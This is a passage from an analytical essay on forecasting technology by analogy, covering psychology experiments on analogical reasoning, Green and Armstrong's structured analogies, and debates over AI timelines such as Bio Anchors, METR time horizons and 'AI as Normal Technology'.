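Citing these experiments in support of the forty-year argument raises another difficulty. Most of them study people who fail to think of something, but the argument is about people who hear a forecast and refuse to believe it. Hardly anyone finds the solution to the nine-dot puzzle, but anyone who sees it can check it in seconds. Similarly, a person in 1965 might never have thought of a pocket telephone with a screen and still have found the idea reasonable when an engineer described it.

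The experiments on exponential growth are more relevant to the argument because participants have to estimate a future quantity. Someone who intuitively expects 600 will probably think a forecast of 22,000 is absurd.

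## Experiments on judging by analogy

Someone who uses the forty-year argument asks listeners to judge a new technology by one past case, computing. Experiments on analogy suggest caution, because people often overlook a comparison that would help them, and irrelevant resemblances can change what they recommend. Some evidence suggests that people forecast better when they first have to list and rate several past cases, but none of it comes from forecasts of technology decades ahead.

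### Noticing a useful comparison

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave American students a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time.

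Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The mines on every road will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so he splits his army into small groups and sends them down all the roads at once. Among students who read this story and a hint that it might help, 76 percent found the solution with many weak rays, compared with 8 percent of students who read no story. In another version, the general sends his troops down the roads in the same way, but only to put on an impressive parade. Of the students who read that version, 49 percent found the solution, so an analogy was more useful when the problems matched as well as the solutions.

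The hint mattered a great deal. In a later experiment, students memorised three stories, including the one about the fortress, for what they thought was a memory test. When the instructions for the puzzle mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 did, although they remembered the story just as well. Two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student made the connection unaided.

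More students noticed the analogy when the fortress was the only story. Of the 37 students who read it, 16 solved the puzzle without a hint, two of them before reading the story, and a hint raised the total to 28. Students who had struggled with the puzzle for ten minutes before reading the story were no more likely to see the connection than those who read the story first.

These groups were small, but the main result has held up. Pedone (2001) reports that in this line of research, typically about 10 percent of people solve the problem without a story, 30 percent solve it with one, and another 50 percent solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and also found that a hint helped significantly. Christensen and Schunn (2005) had a more encouraging result with a set of insight problems. After failing to solve a problem,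 their participants used clues they came across, even though nobody had told them the clues were relevant. This conflicts with the result for the students who struggled with the tumour problem first, and the difference may be due to the problems or to how obvious the clues were.

The speaker supplies the comparison with computing, so the listener doesn't have to notice it. Errors in judgment are more likely to come from cases the speaker leaves out. Someone may know the history of nuclear power well and still not think of it while hearing about cellphones.

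Giving people one analogy can also keep them from suggesting other ideas. Among students without a story, 28 percent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2 percent of those who had read about the attack on the fortress. Those who had read the story also wrote down fewer alternatives to the many-rays solution, 1.17 on average compared with 2.12. The difference is smaller if we count the many-rays solution too, about 1.9 compared with 2.2, so for most students the general's idea took the place of one of their own.

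A misleading story can have a similar effect. In the puzzle, operating was impossible, but 8 of the 10 students who had read about a general digging a tunnel under the mines suggested some kind of operation, compared with 13 of the 30 other students. Half of the students who read no story also suggested an operation, so this is fairly weak evidence.

One student concluded only that the doctor might find new information, as the general had. Gick and Holyoak thought this analogy was too vague to produce a solution. "Computers improved beyond recognition, so perhaps batteries will" is vague in much the same way, since it leaves out how computers improved.

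### Echoes of famous events

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich studied the effect of irrelevant resemblances to past events. Students read about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour, and recommended what the United States should do. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War.

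None of these details affected the choice facing the United States, but students recommended more forceful intervention when the details recalled the Second World War than when they recalled Vietnam. Gilovich similarly found that people thought a young American football player had better prospects if he had some irrelevant connection to an established professional.

The two versions of the crisis differed in several details, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The students also had only a short description, and a real adviser with months of information might pay less attention to how the refugees travelled. But people who judge a forty-year forecast usually have little information too. A company that calls its new battery a "platform" may remind investors of computing, even if the battery has nothing in common with whatever made computers improve.

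### Listing the cases first

People who look for a precedent often stop at one. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, give the example of American officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, based on a comparison with Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most similar site. Critics said Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show it was safe, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

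Sometimes a forecaster already knows the relevant cases but hasn't thought to use them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a course on decision making for Israeli schools. Everyone predicted that a proposal would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked a member with long experience of such projects how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. The team's own project took eight years.

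Green and Armstrong designed their procedure, called structured analogies, to make people do this kind of searching before they settle on an answer. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes if there is a sensible one.
2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five of them.
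3. Each expert describes as many similar past cases as possible, without worrying yet about how similar they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 (no similarity) to 10 (high similarity), and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator turns the answers into a forecast by a rule chosen in advance. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

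For example, one expert had to forecast the result of a hostile bid for a telephone company. The expert listed a bank takeover, a merger of government agencies and a merger of two facilities, and rated them 8, 4 and 3. The bank takeover had the highest rating, so the forecast was that the bid would succeed at about the price offered.

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that the experts wouldn't recognise them. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

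| Conflict | Guessing | Experts' unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists' occupation of a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Pay in professional sport | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Investment in new factories | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| New way of selling appliances | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| River water and a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
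| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

The abstract of the published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), gives the same averages for the two methods. Unaided experts were barely better than guessing. Experience and confidence helped little, at least in these conflicts. In *The Ombudsman*, Green compared 106 forecasts by unaided experts with 169 by novices and found them about equally poor. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, the experts were right 28 percent of the time when they were confident and 41 percent when they weren't.

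An improvement from 32 to 46 percent is useful, but the evidence for it is weak because the roughly 200 forecasts covered only eight conflicts, and two of those produced most of the gain. Without the disputes over sports pay and river water, the averages would be 31 and 36 percent. Green and Armstrong calculated a probability of 0.04 that chance would favour structured analogies this much. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.09. They also didn't randomly assign experts to the two methods, and people willing to fill in the longer form may have been more careful forecasters.

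Experts who listed at least two cases were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those who listed one. Those who also had direct experience of the case they rated most similar were right 60 percent of the time, though that figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Listing more cases may make people more accurate, or people who can think of several cases may know more about the subject. The test didn't separate these explanations.

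The fixed rule in step five was right in 46 percent of forecasts, slightly more than the 42 percent for the experts' own conclusions from the same cases. In 22 forecasts, experts contradicted the cases they had just listed. They were right in a quarter of these, while the rule would have been right in 45 percent. More elaborate rules that combined all the cases, by counting them or weighting them by similarity, were right only 39 or 40 percent of the time.

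Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports a success rate of 45 percent for structured analogies and 62 percent for simulated interaction, in which people act out the roles of the parties. Role-playing is good for predicting what a union will do, but it can't be applied to a technology such as batteries. In an earlier study that Green and Armstrong describe, Shelby McIntyre and colleagues forecast sales during shop promotions from similar past promotions. Their forecasts for two products were no more accurate than those of an expert buyer.

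### Larger sets of cases

Investors and film studios can often find many more precedents than an expert on conflicts can recall. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) studied private-equity investments and found that choosing cases by reference class produced better results than using a few analogies familiar to the investor.

McKinsey's *Taking the "outside view"* describes an exercise of this kind. Members of a private-equity firm forecast the return on one of their current investments by working through its planned steps. Their median forecast was about 50 percent. They then filled in a table comparing the investment with other types, and saw that their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. From this they could see how exceptional their investment would have to be, but the comparison doesn't prove that they were too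 optimistic, because they may have had good reasons to expect a higher return.

Lovallo and colleagues also forecast film revenues with a method that combines a reference class with judgments of similarity. It did better than regression models based on measured features of a film, such as its budget. By contrast, McKinsey quotes the head of a major studio who said he usually compared a new film with one earlier film and had never used more than two.

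These results seem to conflict with Green and Armstrong's finding that the single most similar case beat every combination. This may be because their experts supplied only about two cases for each forecast, and adding one poor match to one good match can easily make a forecast worse. In a large set of films, one unusual film has much less influence, and a forecaster can check which similarities go with similar revenue.

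McKinsey also cites research in which using the correct reference class reduced errors by 70 percent. But it is hard to know which class is correct before the outcome is known, especially for a new technology.

### A forty-year question

The following illustration applies the procedure to an imaginary machine that grows replacement kidneys from a patient's own cells. Suppose a few hospitals start using it in 2026. An enthusiast says that by 2066 it will make kidneys for less than a thousandth of today's cost, and defends this by pointing to computers. The possible outcomes are:

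- **Transformed:** the technology is at least a thousand times cheaper.
- **Common:** many people use it or benefit from it, but its cost has fallen by much less, or not at all.
- **Rare:** hardly anyone uses it.

An imaginary expert compares the kidney machine with five technologies, each over the forty years after it first went into use. It is important to start every case at a similar stage because computing was already a large industry in 1985, and the kidney machine is not. The descriptions in the table are simplified, and the similarity ratings are invented.

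| Technology | At the start | Forty years later | Outcome | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1951: a few organisations buy computers | 1991: computing is over a million times cheaper | Transformed | 3 |
| Civil aviation | 1919: daily flights link London and Paris | 1959: jets carry passengers across the Atlantic | Common | 6 |
| Nuclear power | 1956: Britain opens a power station | 1996: reactors supply about a sixth of the world's electricity | Common | 7 |
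| Crewed spaceflight | 1961: Yuri Gagarin orbits the Earth | 2001: only a few hundred people have reached space | Rare | 4 |
| Telephony | 1878: a commercial exchange opens in Connecticut | 1918: about a third of American homes have a telephone | Common | 2 |

The expert gives nuclear power the highest rating because it also needs costly equipment, specialist staff and a regulator's approval. Aviation comes next because a failure can kill the customer. Computing gets only a 3. Better software might help the machine control the cells, but engineers can't make a replacement kidney cheaper by shrinking it, because it has to be about the size of a natural one.

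Under Green and Armstrong's rule, the forecast is that the machine will be common but nowhere near a thousand times cheaper. Weighting all five cases by similarity gives the same answer. The ratings add up to 22, with 15 (68 percent) for "common", 4 (18 percent) for "rare", and 3 (14 percent) for "transformed". These shares aren't strictly probabilities, because nobody has checked how often outcomes with a 14 percent share occur.

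If computing is the only case, the forecast becomes "transformed" whatever similarity rating the expert gives, because a single case always has the highest rating, even if that rating is 1. So someone who uses computing alone never has to explain why the new machine resembles it.

Someone who thinks software is the main obstacle might rate computing 8, and the rule would then support the enthusiast's view even with all five cases on the list. That could be right, but the enthusiast now has to defend a claim about software that a cell biologist can challenge. Arguing about that claim is more useful than arguing about whether people in 1951 could have imagined a laptop.

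The list can also be challenged because all five technologies are famous and still in use. Passenger airships carried their first paying customers in 1910, and forty years later no airline was flying them. An expert who included airships would need a fourth outcome, "abandoned". In a real forecast, several experts would each make their own list, so that the result didn't depend on one person's choice of cases alone.

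### When there are few precedents

Judging by analogy is much easier for conflicts and films than for the kidney machine. The result of a pay dispute depends mainly on decisions by a few people, and an expert may have sat through similar negotiations. That kind of knowledge seems to help. Experts' forecasts were right 49 percent of the time when based on cases from their own lives or the lives of people close to them, and 37 percent of the time when based on cases they knew only from other accounts. Anyone forecasting forty years of a technology will rely almost entirely on other people's accounts.

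Forecasters also get feedback much more slowly than film studios do. A studio learns within months whether a film earned what it predicted from the most similar earlier films, and can change how it judges similarity. A forecaster who rates nuclear power 7 and computing 3 in 2026 has to wait until 2066 to find out whether the ratings were any good. The historical cases also aren't independent, because cheaper computers helped airlines and telephone companies. Five technologies therefore provide less evidence than five separate experiments would.

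Green and Armstrong acknowledge that their procedure works only if experts can think of analogies, and many of their experts couldn't, even for ordinary conflicts. McKinsey, however, claims that forecasters can find a reference class even for ground-breaking inventions. Its example is the music company EMI, which entered the medical market in the 1970s with the CT scanner, a new kind of X-ray machine. EMI had little experience of selling to hospitals but decided to build the whole business itself. Competitors with better sales and distribution overtook it, and it eventually left the market with losses.

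McKinsey tells this story knowing how it ended, and we can't be sure that a list of earlier cases would have changed EMI's mind. Still, the example suggests separating the parts of a forecast that have precedents from the parts that don't. The scanner was new, but many companies had already tried to sell expensive equipment to hospitals. Someone forecasting the kidney machine could use past cases to estimate how long regulators take to approve a treatment and how quickly hospitals buy new equipment. Biologists would have to judge whether the cells will form a kidney that lasts for decades, and the history of computing would be almost no help to them.

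## The argument in forecasts of artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is much more closely connected to the history of computing than replacement kidneys are. AI systems run on chips, so cheaper chips let developers build larger systems. People who expect dramatic changes from AI can therefore cite progress in computing as one cause of those changes, as well as an analogy for them. Their critics mostly reply that the forecast depends on more than computing power.

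### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse (2025) look back a hundred years instead of forty. They imagine that everything people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The number of transistors on a chip rises a millionfold in four years. MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask readers to imagine all the technology they would expect by 2125 arriving within a decade.

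The thought experiment is mainly about how much time people have to make decisions. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that a 24-hour limit would have pushed them towards a much riskier course. If people also thought and talked ten times faster, the same history would just take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a version in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

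This shows vividly what such a decade would be like, but it is not a reason to expect one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a separate argument for that, based on the growth of research effort. They estimate that human research effort worldwide grows by about 4 percent a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because each system becomes about 10 times cheaper to run and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold. If AI systems one day did as much research as all human researchers together, and both growth rates continued, total research effort would be 13 times larger a year later.

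The objection that research keeps getting harder does not by itself defeat the argument. If chips kept to the pattern that Bloom and colleagues found, then after a century of doubling every two years, the next doubling would need about 1,100 times as many researchers as the first. Fitting that century of progress into a decade would take ten times as many, or about 11,000 times the original effort. Effort that grew 25-fold a year would pass that level in three years. The calculation does not show that chips themselves could keep doubling for a century, which the size of atoms rules out.

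The argument is weaker where research needs more than thought. A chip factory takes years to build, and extra researchers can't shorten a drug trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up far more than particle physics or drug development. They still expect about a century's progress in a decade once AI can replace human researchers, even if developers soon stop using more computing power to build each new system. How much of that progress would come within the decade depends on how much of it requires only thought.

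### Looking back seven years

A newer version of the argument looks back only to about 2018 or 2020. In 2018, large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, were a minor research topic. Most people would have thought it absurd to predict that within seven years companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on these models, and that the models would solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Both had happened by 2025, so the argument's proponents think it unreasonable to rule out a comparable change in the next seven years.

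MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar comparison. The best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. In early 2023, the best models did little better than guessing on difficult science questions, and two years later the best new models outscored experts with PhDs.

This version avoids the weakest part of the forty-year argument because its past case and its forecast concern the same technology. Some causes of the progress can also be measured. OpenAI used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective computing to build GPT-4 as it had used for GPT-2 about four years earlier. Effective computing also counts improvements in methods, so a method that halves the calculations needed for a given result doubles the effective computing.

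But seven years is a short record. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 14-year forecast more than twice the variance when it is based on seven years of data rather than forty. With seven years of data, two-thirds of the variance comes from not knowing the true rate of progress.

Forecasters can also easily choose a starting date that suits their argument. The main method for training neural networks dates from 1970, and the first result that convinced most of the field came in 2012. Someone who starts in 1970 finds that a good idea in AI can take about forty years to produce convincing results. The choice of topic matters too. People choose language models for the comparison because they know how well those turned out. Waymo, by contrast, opened a commercial self-driving car service in Phoenix in 2018, and seven years later it still served only a handful of American cities.

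### Cotra's forecast from computing power

Some forecasters have tried to replace the analogy with a calculation. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at the same time. Supercomputers passed that speed years before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

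Ajeya Cotra made a far more careful attempt in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when developers would be able to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly any mental work a person can. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, or weights, by running huge amounts of data through it. If E is the effective computing available for training today, R is the amount AGI requires, and effective computing grows by a factor g each year, then

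years until AGI = log(R/E) / log(g)

Cotra could estimate E and g from data, but for R she used comparisons with biology, which gave the forecast its nickname, "Bio Anchors." One was the computing power of a human brain. Another was the total number of calculations done by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history, most of them nematode worms. She weighted and combined the comparisons, which put the median date for AGI at around 2050.

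Six years later, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He relied on John Crox, who checked Cotra's assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, against data from the research group Epoch. The last row of the table applies the formula to a trillion-fold gap between E and R, about the size Alexander mentions.

| | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch's figures |
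|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computing used for training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective computing | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to grow a trillion-fold | 22 years | 12 years |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. About three-quarters of her error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithms. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers would have no simple benchmark to aim at. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system was easy by 2019. At Epoch's rate, the computing needed halves in less than eight months.

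Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The same sensitivity to growth rates makes forty-year forecasts so uncertain, though here the forecaster was too cautious.

The range around Cotra's forecast was also too narrow. Alexander reports that her model gave less than a 10 percent chance that AGI would arrive as early as the typical forecaster now expects. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for using a single number for the rate of algorithmic progress when the rate was highly uncertain.

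### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021, before most of these data existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He thought the date of AGI depended on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. We have a reliable graph of only the first. He illustrated the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if that were exactly true, we couldn't calculate when the world would end, because nobody knows what the minimum is today.

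He thought comparisons with the brain could not supply the missing number, because machines and brains use computing so differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thought calculations per second were no better a guide, and only seemed better because people know less about how brains calculate than about how brains use energy.

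A detail that came to light later supports him. Cotra estimated that a machine would be roughly 300 times less efficient than a brain. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a point from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that her reference points for this figure included how much less efficient a dialysis machine is than a kidney, and how much more efficient a solar panel is than a leaf. These comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

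Cotra's best defence is that errors in the computing requirement, R, matter less than they seem to. If effective computing grows 10.7-fold a year, an error of a factor of a thousand in R moves the forecast date by about three years. At the 3.6-fold growth she expected, it moves the date by more than five years. Alexander adds that Cotra's highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, so dropping them barely changes the result.

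The LessWrong essay *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* makes a good case against trusting the middle of a forecast whose extremes are absurd. Its example is an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5 percent, but whose range runs from the end of the economy at the Second Coming to a vast boom when aliens share their technology. The extremes may cancel, but a prime minister would still doubt the numbers in between, because they came from the same economist.

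Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a different route to AGI if the current one looked slow. Commentators disagree about whether they have. Since 2024, developers have improved their models by letting them calculate for longer before they answer. Alexander considers this too small a change to count, and thinks progress has mostly followed the smooth path that Cotra assumed. The LessWrong essay counts it as the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant, because GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with at most about ten times the training computing, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter replied that the new method soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't keep replacing larger training runs.

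The essay concludes that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong, but nobody can score the date yet, because people still dispute what would count as AGI and 2050 is a long way off. We can score the growth rates, and Cotra was nearly right about hardware and badly wrong about algorithms. That fits Yudkowsky's warning about the factors nobody could graph. But her structure was useful because it let Crox find and correct the mistake, which would not have been possible with a forecast that rested on an analogy with the past forty years.

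### Aeroplanes, rockets and the Moon

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered AI forecasts with an analogy in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020. He compared early AI to balloons and gliders, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and travel, and he expected AI to have effects on that scale. But he compared reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no improvement to winged aircraft could achieve. It required rockets, which work on different principles.

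He added that we don't know how strong the gravity is. If the Earth were much larger, chemical rockets might never have reached orbit, and two centuries ago nobody could have calculated whether they would. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the unknown requirement but drew almost the opposite conclusion about how soon AI might arrive.

Brooks admits that he held his beliefs first and then looked for an analogy to fit them. Wings fail on the way to the Moon because there is no air, but Brooks doesn't identify what deep learning will run out of, which is a crucial gap in the analogy. A commenter also noted that there are plenty of useful systems between a calculator and a human mind, each of which may help people build the next, whereas there is nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon.

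Brooks has also tested his own scepticism against later events, which few forecasters do. In a 1988 trade magazine column, *AI: great expectations*, he gave examples of inflated hopes. In a 1949 book, Edmund Berkeley, who had seen computers do 500 multiplications a second, imagined machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Brooks also wrote that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that people would soon stop programming computers and just talk to neural networks in English.

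When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he granted that machines now take dictation, translate and write programs on request. He still thinks the forecasts were unwarranted when people made them. Today's translation machines are about a hundred billion times faster than Berkeley's, and Berkeley could not have known whether or when anyone would build them. The professor's machine had 102 adjustable weights. Brooks also reread the 1962 paper and found that he had exaggerated its claims.

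A listener in 1949 who called Berkeley's forecast absurd would have been wrong about two of the three machines, but would have been right for decades not to plan around it. The forty-year argument is a fair warning against dismissing such forecasts as absurd, but it is little help in deciding whether to plan around them.

In *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks such analogies are popular because nobody has a theory of what AI companies are building. Isaac Newton could in principle have used the Apollo rocket's weight, thrust and fuel to work out whether it would reach the Moon. Nobody can do the same for language models, because we don't know why they work so well, how far they can improve, or how far they have to go. Evans calls it a basic fallacy to argue that because people were wrong about one technology, they must be wrong about another, and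 he applies this to both sides. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky claimed that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. His mistake doesn't show that today's optimists are wrong, though Evans thinks it should make us hesitate.

Evans is right about the theory, but people can forecast some things without one. Farmer and Lafond's formula predicts the price of solar panels tolerably well without any physics. But a trend alone doesn't show what level AI would have to reach to match people. Evans wrote that nobody could put people and ChatGPT on the same chart and draw a line to where they meet. Researchers have since tried to build such a chart.

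### Forecasts that proved too cautious

The research organisation METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long each task would take a human expert. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. The measure puts people and machines on one scale, at least for software.

Cotra, who now works at METR, used the scale to make a forecast on January 14, 2026. The best system then had a time horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than 40.

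Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too low, and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. Rising from 12 hours in February to 100 in December would require the score to double about every three months. The year is not over, and the measurement is imprecise. The 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of those at least sometimes, and four reliably.

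She also doubts that longer tasks are harder in the way the scale implies. A month-long project is often a set of smaller jobs, while a one-hour bug fix can't be split among ten people. If AI systems can do each job and keep good enough records for the next one, a horizon of 80 hours might be enough for projects of almost any length. She doesn't expect this to work fully, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months.

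Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for specialists and for "superforecasters," people with excellent records on short-range questions. Several questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests by the middle of the decade. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the progress that occurred.

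| Test | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9% | 21% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 7% | 25% |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20% | 44% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2% | 9% |

The specialists did better, but they too thought each of these results unlikely. The four tests aren't independent, since the same advances in language models improved results on all of them. Still, in 2026 progress on several benchmarks again beat the median forecast, this time from a panel of AI experts that the institute now runs regularly.

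This is much stronger support for taking bold AI forecasts seriously than anything about 1965. The questions had precise answers, the forecasters gave probabilities in advance, and the errors went in the same direction and involved the same technology. People who forecast the next benchmark result should probably aim higher than feels natural. But developers choose benchmarks because they are easy to score, and then work hard to beat them, so we cannot infer from a run of surprises on tests how well AI will do at work that nobody has turned into a test.

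Some forecasters have used time horizons to replace Cotra's weakest number. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates the computing this requires from measured time horizons instead of comparisons with worms and dialysis machines. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August the project's dates had become slightly earlier. Forecasters must still decide what time horizon is long enough, so the uncertainty Yudkowsky raised about the requirement is smaller but remains.

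### From the laboratory to the workplace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if AI keeps improving quickly, it will not transform society quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact," they write (quoted in Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They say that both hopeful and frightening forecasts treat AI as something like a new species, and they reject that comparison.

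*AI as Normal Technology* separates several stages that forecasts often treat as one. In his slides for it, Narayanan uses software as an example. The language model is the invention, and a code editor that uses it is the product. Some individuals then start making simple apps with it, and much later society may adapt to software that everyone customises for themselves. Each stage has its own speed, and he stresses that a test of a model can't show whether a product is useful. As the British magazine Prospect describes the argument, AI will take decades to transform most fields even if the models keep improving rapidly.

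Safety is one reason hospitals are slow to adopt AI. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that a tool for predicting sepsis, already in use at hundreds of American hospitals, had missed two-thirds of cases there. Hospitals that know about this will want long trials before they trust the next tool. Radiology shows a similar gap between what AI can do and how much it changes medical work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Programs now read many kinds of scan well, but the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

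In surveys, firms' use of AI has also grown more slowly than benchmark performance. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share that reported using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to nearly 10 percent two years later. That is less than a threefold increase, while time horizons that double a little less than twice a year would have grown more than tenfold over the same period. At the end of 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any part of the business, and the figure rose to about 18 percent, but most of that jump came from the new question.

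We should be careful with this comparison because a share of firms can't exceed 100 percent, while a time horizon has no such limit. The survey also counts a firm that tries a chatbot once the same as one that rebuilds its business around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

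The survey doesn't show that AI is spreading slowly by historical standards either. AI use among firms grew in two years by about the same factor as electric lighting in American homes did in eight, from 1899 to 1907. AI spread faster partly because subscribing to a chatbot is much easier than wiring a house. When factories adopted electricity, the hard part was rearranging the work, as Paul David found with the dynamo, and the Census question doesn't measure whether firms are rearranging work around AI.

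So capability and adoption support different analogies. Forecasts of test scores or the price of running a model should be compared with the record of computing, where extrapolating measured trends has worked fairly well and experts have recently underestimated progress. For forecasts about hospitals or output per hour, the better comparison is electricity, which worked decades before most of its benefit arrived. Much of the public argument comes from people who use evidence about one to draw conclusions about the other. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a case where this mistake favoured its own side. Interest in the original essay rose when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a single product release is weak evidence about a thesis like theirs.

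Using electricity as the reference class for AI adoption also needs a defence. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Olivia Helen S. objects that a gradual start doesn't prove AI will continue like earlier technologies. The best reason to doubt the analogy is that a sufficiently capable AI system might help its owner adopt it, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign the factory. The system might write the software, train the staff and fill in the regulator's forms, or it might do a remote worker's job without any redesign. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that someone still has to be liable when the system makes a mistake, and that hospitals will still require trials even if AI speeds up the paperwork.

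The two analogies are hardest to reconcile in AI research itself. A company that develops AI can use a new model as soon as it works, with no customers to persuade and few outside approvals to seek, so the usual delays in adoption hardly apply. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast starts from this kind of research, while Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from hospitals and offices. Both could be right for some years, with AI companies automating much of their own programming while most other workplaces change slowly. They disagree about what happens when the results have to be applied in the physical world. The time needed to run a drug trial or build a chip factory will be better evidence on that than another benchmark.
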